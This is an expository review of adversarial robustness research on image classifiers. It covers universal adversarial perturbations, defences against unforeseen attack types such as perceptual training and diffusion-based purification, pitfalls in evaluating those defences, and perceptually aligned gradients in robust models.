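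Shafahi and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Under tailored attacks, the universally trained network was 17.21% accurate and the PGD-trained network was 45.8% accurate. Universal training still improved tailored robustness, since the standard network scored zero. The size of that improvement depends on training details that hardly affect universal robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues updated δ with Adam, a common optimiser, accuracy under universal attack was almost unchanged at 91.6%, but accuracy under tailored PGD was only 2.57%.

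Xu and Singh found something similar with certified training. For each image, their method uses only the perturbations found for other images in the batch. When they added the image's own perturbations, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while the proved accuracy under universal perturbations hardly changed, from 39.88% to 40.06%. Training for robustness to tailored attacks seems to cause much of the accuracy loss, so a defender who expects only universal attacks can keep considerably more accuracy by leaving it out. Xu and Singh warn that defending only against universal attacks gives a false sense of security wherever tailored attacks are feasible.

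Universal adversarial training may also help attackers. Shafahi and colleagues built tailored attacks on several CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on the others. Attacks built on the universally trained network cut a standard network's accuracy to 22.0%, while those built on the PGD-trained network cut it only to 77.4%. The researchers point out that an attacker could strengthen a transferred attack by first training the surrogate network against universal perturbations.

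### Repairing a finished network

Most experiments on universal and shared adversarial training date from 2017 to 2020, and later methods mostly aim to reduce the computation required. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes an adversarial training method that builds separate perturbations for each class and runs the attack and the weight updates in parallel. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method had higher accuracy under universal attack than earlier methods and took less time to train.

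Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start with a network that someone else has already trained. They rescale the activations of a hidden layer into proportions p that add up to 1, and compute the layer's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is high when many units share the activity and low when a few dominate. A targeted universal perturbation pushes every image into a class the attacker chooses. In deep layers, images with such a perturbation had clearly lower entropy than unaltered images. Sun and colleagues infer that a few strong features in the perturbation overwhelm the features of the original image.

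The repair imitates this effect without computing any universal perturbations. The trainer alters each image step by step, within a size limit, to lower the entropy of a deep layer, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Unaltered images are mixed in to preserve ordinary accuracy. This is in effect adversarial training in which the attacker lowers entropy instead of raising the loss. The repair needs at most 5% of the training set.

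Across seven networks and five datasets, the repair cut the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%. It took 19 minutes on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. But Sun and colleagues had built those perturbations before the repair, and Hayes and Danezis's networks also resisted old perturbations. When Sun and colleagues built new ones against six repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one of them.

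That is still a large improvement on the 81.3% that the same attack achieved before the repair, and much better than Hayes and Danezis's 25% reduction. But the two results are not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues ran one new round of attacks instead of 20, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the image is assigned to the chosen class. Average accuracy under the new attacks was 48.6%, so many images were misclassified into other classes. The repair is also less effective against perturbations meant to cause any error. After the repair, those built on the original networks succeeded 30.0% of the time, down from 90.7%, and 55.9% of the time on a VGG-19 network for ImageNet.

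Sun and colleagues conclude that their method, Democratic Training, beats adversarial training, but this depends on the form of adversarial training. With the same few images and the same number of attack steps, PGD training left targeted attacks succeeding 45.5% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 16.8 points. TRADES, another well-known form, cut the success rate to 2.2% and left accuracy under attack at 81.6%, compared with 69.3% for Democratic Training, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. The main advantage of Democratic Training is that it reduces ordinary accuracy so little.

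*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also provides some evidence from larger models. It tests universal perturbations on CLIP encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that can be matched with text. Perturbations with a budget of 12 removed 69% to 76% of the accuracy of nine ordinary encoders, averaged over eight datasets. Two encoders that had undergone adversarial training with tailored attacks lost 13.4% and 6.6%. Their training budget was 2, so they were protected well beyond what the training covered, though the ordering of risks guarantees nothing at 12. However, the attacks were built on other encoders without adversarial training, and attacks built on the adversarially trained encoders themselves might be much more effective.

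### Small datasets and known attacks

The results depend heavily on how well the attacker searches. Shafahi and colleagues attacked one standard CIFAR-10 network with several search methods at the same budget. Its accuracy fell to 42.56% with plain gradient steps and to 13.79% with steps that used only the gradient's sign. Testing only the first method would have made this undefended network seem considerably robust. On ImageNet, the older algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left Inception-v1 with 40.7% accuracy, while Shafahi and colleagues' newer attack left it with 19.8% after the same number of passes through the same images.

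The same doubt applies to the figures for hardened networks. The budgets that Mummadi and colleagues report are upper limits on the perturbation size needed to cause 75% errors, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation that does so. The near-zero proved accuracy that Xu and Singh found for universal training does not rule out such a perturbation. Researchers also keep developing new search methods. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm, which few had tried for universal attacks.

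CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, so it is a poor guide to harder tasks. PGD training at a budget of 8 is practical there and already stops nearly all known universal attacks at that budget. The ImageNet experiments had no PGD-trained baseline at a budget of 10, so they can't show whether universal training would keep its advantage over a network that resists tailored attacks of the same size. Sun and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, for future work. None of these defence experiments varied network size while holding everything else fixed. AlexNet and ResNet-101 differ in far more than size, so the hardened ResNet-101's higher score is not evidence that scale helped.

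## Attacks of a kind not seen in training

Every perturbation in the tests so far added small amounts to an image's pixel values, and the defender had trained on perturbations of that kind. An attacker can also bend an image slightly, tint it or cover it with fog. Adversarial training lowers the loss only over the set S of alterations used in training, so its objective does not cover any others.

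### Kinds of alteration

The two most common threat models limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞) or the total change to the image (ℓ2), and each allows attacks that the other forbids. On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value from zero to full brightness, or 32 values by 45/255 each. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids both changes but allows a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values at once, which has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 and exceeds the ℓ2 limit.

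A spatial warp, which researchers usually make with an attack called StAdv, moves pixels a short distance instead of changing their brightness. If a warp shifts the edge between a black area and a white one by one pixel, the pixel values along that edge change by 255, although the picture looks the same. A recolouring attack applies one function to all the colours in an image, for example making every green slightly bluer. Kang and colleagues added simulated fog and snow in 2019. Fog, snow and patches that cover part of an image may be obvious, but they needn't change what the image shows.

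*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measured how far several kinds of attack move an image. Pixel-based distances varied enormously between kinds of attack, even when people found the changes about equally hard to see. A limit on pixel distance loose enough to allow warps would therefore also allow changes that ruin the image. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the images vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to warps. Language models have a similar weakness when an attack string is placed in a part of the prompt where it did not appear in training.

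### Training on one kind and testing on another

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, each against one kind of attack, and tested every network on four kinds. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, later used the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and warps as baselines for their defence. The last column gives the share of images on which a network withstood all four attacks.

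| Trained on | Unaltered | ℓ∞, budget 8 | ℓ2, budget 1 | Warps | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

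The ℓ∞-trained network loses most of its robustness under ℓ2 attacks and nearly all of it under warps. The warp-trained network has almost no protection against other attacks. Training on ℓ∞ attacks helps a lot against recolouring, but training on recolouring gives only 8.5% against ℓ∞ attacks.

One fix is to train on all four kinds of attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on whichever attack did the most damage to each image, accuracy against all four rose to 21.4%, but accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone fell to 25.7%. This method also multiplies the training time by the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for each step is much quicker, but accuracy against all four reached only 0.7%. Both methods require the trainer to think of every attack in advance.

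### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training on a single, broader set that includes most alterations people can't see. They needed a distance that tracks human vision, and used one called LPIPS. To compare two images, it runs both through a neural network, normalises the activations in every layer, and measures how far apart the two resulting lists of numbers φ are:

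$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The training objective is the usual one, except that a limit on the distance d replaces the pixel budget. In a check of this distance, people saw an original image and an altered one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. The average distance computed with AlexNet for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people reported a difference.

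On CIFAR-10, perceptual training that measured distance with AlexNet's activations achieved 27.8% accuracy against all four attacks without training on any of them, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%. A version that used the activations of the network being trained had 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 21.9% against all four attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with JPEG-based attacks added as a fifth kind, perceptual training achieved 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

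The gains against the named attacks are real, but the networks did badly against a thorough search within the perceptual threat model itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the better CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy, at half the distance limit used in that network's training. On the ImageNet subset, no network kept more than 2.4% accuracy. This may be partly because the networks were trained against a faster, less thorough version of the attack.

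The results also depend on the distance limit. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) repeated the AlexNet version with half the limit. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 86.6%, but accuracy against all four attacks was only 2.1%, little better than with ordinary ℓ∞ training. A defender who has never seen the attacks has no obvious way to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues add that perceptual training largely anticipates warps and recolouring, because the perceptual attack includes a large portion of them.

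### Limiting how far features move

Dai and colleagues ask what can be guaranteed when the attacker's set of alterations T is strictly larger than the training set S. They split a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a threat model N, where N(x) contains every permitted version of the image x:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

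This is the greatest distance between the features of two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here σ limits how much a change in the features can change the classifier's output, and ρ limits how much a change in that output can change the loss. The worst image in T(x) and the original x both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the maximum in the definition, and their losses differ by at most ρσ times that maximum. The loss on x is no greater than the worst loss over S(x). Averaging over images gives the bound.

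Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose. In most of their experiments h is the whole network, so σ is 1, and ρ is √2 for cross-entropy loss. If the outputs could move by 5 on average, the bound would allow the loss to rise by about 7, while random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

A trainer can't measure variation over T without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues assume an "expansion function" that bounds the variation over T given the variation over S. They prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors and ℓp attacks. In standard training, where S contains only the original image, no such function exists in general, because the variation over S is zero regardless of the variation over T. For deep networks they have measurements but no proof. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks, variation over larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets stayed below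 a fairly shallow straight line when plotted against variation over S.

Their defence adds the variation over S to the adversarial training loss as a penalty. For an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 4.38% to 18.62% when the attacker could use warps as well as ℓ∞ changes. Accuracy against a union of larger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, warps and recolouring rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. The penalty worked better with perceptual training at the smaller limit, where it raised accuracy against four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points. This is a much better trade-off than perceptual training alone gives, but the model still misclassifies three quarters of images under at least one attack.

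In 2019, Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training as a different remedy. The network learns to become less confident as an ℓ∞ perturbation grows, and the system rejects low-confidence inputs. Dai and colleagues describe the aim as extending protection to stronger attacks, including larger perturbations. Rejection changes what counts as success, so the results aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above. Rejection suits a spam filter that can pass doubtful messages to a person, but an automatic braking system still has to act on the frame it rejects. An attacker may also achieve their goal just by making the system reject everything.

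### Purifying images with diffusion models

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to clean the image first. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. DiffPure first mixes the attacked image x_a with Gaussian noise z:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

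It then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A larger t* means a smaller α and more noise. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer, but too much noise also erases the object in the picture.

DiffPure never trains on attacks, so it might protect against all kinds equally. With a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks and 55.0% under warps. DiffPure was more accurate than every network in the table above, even on the attack that network had trained on. Nie and colleagues noted that purification is slow and can't defend against colour corruptions.

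This defence is hard to test because an attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and fresh noise changes the gradients every time. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process and averaged them over 20 random draws. Under the same attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with Lee and Kim's. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

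*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 44.53% accuracy for DiffPure under ℓ∞ attacks, and *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure. Chen and colleagues also tested DiffPure against warps, using a larger classifier than Nie and colleagues had, and found 12.89% accuracy where Nie and colleagues had found 55.0%. Which defence looks better now depends on the attack. In the comparisons in *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaged gradients.

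### Randomness and repeated attempts

Three teams had estimated DiffPure's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at around 45%, but their tests were still too easy. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that testing each attacked image once doesn't account for attackers who resubmit it. If an image fools 20% of random purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

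Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, adopted this stricter test and corrected errors they found in earlier gradient code, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a mistake. They also tested a stronger defence, which purifies an image many times and takes a majority vote.

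In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) examined how much of the protection came from randomness by using the same noise to build and test each attack. The CIFAR-10 estimates below come from different classifiers and small samples of images.

| Test of DiffPure or a close equivalent | Source | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
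| PGD, averaged gradients | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Majority vote over ten purifications | Kassis and colleagues | 39.45% |
| PGD, same noise for attack and test | Liu and Wei | 23.7% |
| Any error in ten purifications | Kassis and colleagues | 17.19% |

Liu and Wei's test assumes that the attacker knows the noise in advance, which is unrealistic if the defender draws new noise each time, but it separates the protection that comes from randomness from any other protection. Each draw of noise acts like a different model, so an attack built on one draw has to transfer to another. Perturbations built on two draws had an average correlation of 0.08, and accuracy was still 77.4% when an attack built on one draw was used against the next. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also concludes that these defences rely mainly on randomness to evade attacks.

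Purification does not seem to restore the original image. Liu and Wei found that it more than tripled the average ℓ2 distance from the original, from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise fixed, the remaining protection comes from compression. Purification shrank the radius of a cluster of slightly different images from 1.00 to 0.24, which leaves fewer of them across a decision boundary. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations into consistent directions instead of reversing them.

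An attacker can look for a perturbation that transfers across most draws. Kassis and colleagues built one by changing neighbouring pixels together, in broad, smooth patterns that added noise does not easily hide. They limited the perceptual distance instead of the pixel change. Under majority voting, the attack reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% across ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, accuracy was still only 0.78%. The attack is a fair test of purification as a defence against unseen threats, which is how Nie and colleagues had presented it. It doesn't refute claims about the ℓ∞ budget, because the alterations fall outside that budget.

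Reported scores are high again for newer purifiers. Under the smooth-pattern attack, *TARO* (2026) gives 90.10% for its own method, 85.41% for another recent one and 0.0% for a standard purifier. The test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. These scores call for caution because Kassis and colleagues found that the test behind the 92.67% accuracy reported for MimicDiffusion, another purifier, had not computed meaningful gradients. With working gradients, its accuracy was 2.73% if any error counted and 25.78% under majority voting.

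Such mistakes are likely because attacks on purifiers can take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a weakened purifier with just nine denoising steps reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but one high-end graphics processor could process only 16 images a day.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

Chen and colleagues use a diffusion model to classify images, without a separate classifier. The system first changes each pixel value by up to 8 to make the image more typical of the training data. It then adds noise, uses the model to predict that noise given each class label in turn, and chooses the label with the smallest error.

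On CIFAR-10, the full method had 89.85% accuracy on unaltered images, 75.67% under ℓ∞ attacks, 82.03% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and 89.45% under warps. Without the nudging step, the noise-prediction classifier had only 35.94% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which means much of the ℓ∞ robustness depends on that step.

Chen and colleagues checked for misleading gradients more carefully than most. Their gradients hardly varied between random draws. With one nudging step, accuracy was 69.53% under an attack using exact gradients and 69.92% under one using approximate gradients. The full method takes five steps, for which exact gradients needed too much memory, so the headline figure comes from an attack using approximate gradients.

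The results on warps are harder to believe. Without nudging, accuracy was 93.55% both on unaltered images and under warps, so the attack apparently did not lower accuracy at all on the 512 test images. The classifier may be insensitive to small warps, or the search for damaging warps may have failed. Increasing the size of the warps until the attack succeeded would help to show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues measured all these figures themselves, and the history of DiffPure is a good reason to want measurements from another team.

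### Larger models and more data

Kang and colleagues built the first benchmark specifically for unforeseen attacks, using fog, snow, JPEG-based changes and a striped texture called Gabor noise. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary of the results, defences usually didn't generalise well to attacks they weren't trained on. Later comparisons mostly use warps and recolouring, and provide little evidence that model size alone helps.

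Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10 against ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10. The larger network did slightly better on the attack used in training, at 49.86% against 47.47%. It did worse when the attacker could also use warps, at 2.28% against 4.38%, and on the union of all the attacks, at 1.10% against 2.48%. The architectures differ in more than size, and such small differences could be noise, but the larger network showed no improvement on these broader attacks.

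Chen and colleagues tested a much larger model, a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ changes with extra images from a diffusion model. It was 70.90% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 69.73% under the smaller ℓ2 attacks, but only 2.93% under warps. Laidlaw and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 49.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 4.8% under warps. Greater size and more data greatly improved robustness to bounded pixel changes but did not improve robustness to warps.

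Accuracy under unseen attacks also depends on the dataset. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 kept 34.27% accuracy when the attacker could also warp the images, compared with 49.63% under ℓ∞ attacks alone. The near-total failures on CIFAR-10 may exaggerate the problem for larger images. The extra images in Chen and colleagues' comparison showed the same ten classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining on much broader data would help.

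## What the gradients of robust models show

Robust accuracy measures how often a network is right under attack, but not how the successful attacks change the image. An adversarially trained network might fail only when an attack adds real features of another class, which might fool people too, or it might still fail on images that people recognize easily. Researchers have looked for evidence in the gradients of these networks, which look very different from those of networks with standard training.

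### Turning a gradient into a picture

An input gradient, which PGD follows to raise the loss, has one number for each colour value in the image (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), so it can be shown as a picture of the same size. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) clipped the gradient values to within three standard deviations of their mean and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, like ordinary brightness values.

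Pictures of the gradients looked like noise for networks with standard training, but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained networks. Researchers now call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and described their experiments as "only exploratory".

A noisy gradient is weak evidence about which features a standard network uses. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training constrains a model's gradients more, because it uses them to build its attacks.

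Tsipras and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why the two kinds of training differ. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that matches the label, say, 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of them all predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 against the label makes that average wrong more than 99% of the time. In this model, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy against attacks of this size.

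On such data, a linear classifier relies on the weak features after standard training. After adversarial training, it relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A linear classifier's input gradient is proportional to its weights, so the gradient is spread across thousands of weak features after standard training and concentrated on the strong feature after adversarial training.

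All classifiers with standard training on this data have the same weakness, so one attack transfers between them. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason that attacks transfer more generally. The attack is also universal within a class, because the shift depends only on the label. In this model, adversarial training removes both weaknesses but lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Real images probably don't divide so neatly, although Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for two of the MNIST digits.

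### Following the gradient

When Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training, the attacked images often looked like another class for robust networks, but like noisy copies of the original for standard networks. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same procedure to generate pictures. They drew a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of one class, then followed the gradient of a robust ResNet-50 to raise that class's score. The same network could also fill in missing parts of a photograph or turn a sketch of an animal into a realistic picture.

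On ImageNet, the generated pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is higher when another network classifies the pictures confidently. The pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to the scoring network.

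The classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate. Robust classifiers can also rely on the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, it relied on the background instead of the animal, so following its gradient did not produce a sensible translation between the two.

Networks can have aligned gradients without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an image. The network was trained on images with random noise but no adversarial images. Changing an image along the network's gradient, averaged over 20 draws of noise, produced recognisable objects, though one image of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes. At higher noise levels, the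 changes tended to form a single coherent object instead of scattered parts. This suggests that aligned gradients come from robustness itself rather than from a particular training method. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) found aligned gradients in adversarially trained networks that label every pixel.

The effect also appears in models that connect images with text. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP image encoders on attacked ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 4. They then changed a plain grey image until its encoding matched a photograph's. The ordinary encoder produced noise, and the robust one produced a picture with the right content.

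Croce and colleagues also measured how often models agreed with people about which of two images was more similar to a reference image, which is firmer evidence than judging pictures by eye. One ordinary CLIP encoder agreed with 85.1% of people's choices, and its robust version agreed with 91.1%. When an attacker altered the reference image within the perturbation limit used in adversarial training, agreement fell to zero for the ordinary encoder and 71.8% for the robust one.

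Researchers now use the gradients of robust models as tools. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses them to guide an image generator, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find meaningful changes that alter another classifier's prediction. Robust gradients also pose a privacy risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients attackers use to reconstruct private training data generally have more recognisable structure in more robust models.

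### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks for alignment without any attacked images. They added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\ g(x,t)\right)\right]$$

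Here f(x)_t is the network's score for class t, C is the number of classes, and g(x,t) is a direction that should make the image x look more like class t. The penalty, weighted by λ, is zero when the network's gradient points exactly along g.

Nobody knows the ideal direction g, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest points from the image towards the average of all training images in class t. A better one uses a diffusion model. It takes the direction in which the model would move a noisy image when given the image's class, and subtracts the direction in which the model would move it without the class.

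They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Alignment alone gives a lot of robustness, especially to ℓ2 attacks, though usually less than adversarial training against the same attack. When the ℓ2 budget was doubled to 1, alignment had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ℓ2 adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, alignment beat adversarial training by almost 20 percentage points under ℓ2 attacks. Adding the alignment penalty to TRADES adversarial training raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 43.54% to 45.78%.

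These experiments are good evidence that the link runs in both directions, since Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients and then measured robustness. Increasing λ also improved both. But the penalty may help simply because it makes the network's gradients smoother, as the direction from an image to a class average changes very little between similar images. Training towards equally smooth but meaningless directions would help separate the two effects.

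Aligned gradients do not guarantee much robustness, however, so inspecting them cannot replace attacking the network. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 1 to 8. Even the network trained at 1 had gradients that matched the original image well. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about 91%, the same as with standard training, but fell to 34.33% under attacks with a budget of 4 and 4.53% with a budget of 8. The network trained at 8 was 47.37% accurate under attacks with a budget of 8.

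### Robustness to changes that leave the image manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers often simplify this part to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, and moving off it adds something like noise. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it.

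For very small noise this is a theorem. Let u be random noise, and let u_off be the part of it at right angles to the manifold. The network's output changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by the noise, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\mathrm{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}\ \approx\ \frac{\|\nabla_{\mathrm{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity is to changes off the manifold, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the manifold. If the gradient has length 4 along the manifold and 3 off it, its total length is 5, so both sides equal 3²/5², or 36%.

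Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier, one based on the exact process that generates the images, has gradients that lie only along the part of the manifold that matters for the label. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the background is irrelevant, the classifier's gradient is confined to the animal.

Their explanation for this effect is plausible but unproved. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, while the ordinary loss rewards sensitivity to differences between real images, which lie along the manifold. A network can therefore reduce the penalty more easily by becoming insensitive to changes off the manifold, because this need not add errors on real images.

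Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with several kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lay along the manifold. They found three regimes as they strengthened the training:

- Under weak robustness, the networks are accurate but still sensitive to changes off the manifold.
- Under Bayes-aligned robustness, they lose much of that sensitivity, stay accurate and have the most meaningful gradients.
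- Under excessive robustness, they also become insensitive to changes along the manifold, and both accuracy and alignment fall.

The alignment score uses LPIPS to compare each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would move the image to make it more typical of its class. Alignment rose gradually and peaked in the middle regime. Aggarwal and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their weakest network was somewhat robust and they judged its gradients by eye.

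The theory gives some reason to expect that robust training makes universal attacks harder. A pattern that pushes images off the manifold should have little effect on a Bayes-aligned network, and few fixed patterns could move thousands of different photographs along the manifold. But the theorem concerns the average effect of tiny random noise, while an attacker searches for the worst perturbation of a definite size, which may lie in a direction to which the network is still sensitive.

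### Recognisable patterns in universal perturbations

Universal perturbations can contain recognisable features even when the network has only standard training. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, built targeted universal perturbations for a ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When magnified, these contained shapes like birds, dogs' heads and the outlines of cars, while perturbations tailored to a single image looked meaningless.

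Park and colleagues cut random patches from the universal perturbations and tested each separately. The patches that most often produced the target class also looked most like it. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations tailored to individual images did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' suggestion that universal perturbations can't exploit the positions of edges in particular images.

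They also tested whether the perturbations contained information that helps a network recognise real objects. They gave every training image a random new label, added a perturbation towards that label, and trained a fresh network on the result. A network trained with perturbations tailored to individual images reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one trained with universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Accuracy fell to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images, although recognisable shapes became obvious in the perturbations only at around 64 images.

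Universal perturbations also transferred less well than tailored ones, both to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that networks share fewer of these features. An attack that works on many images may therefore be more specific to one model, at least among networks with standard training.

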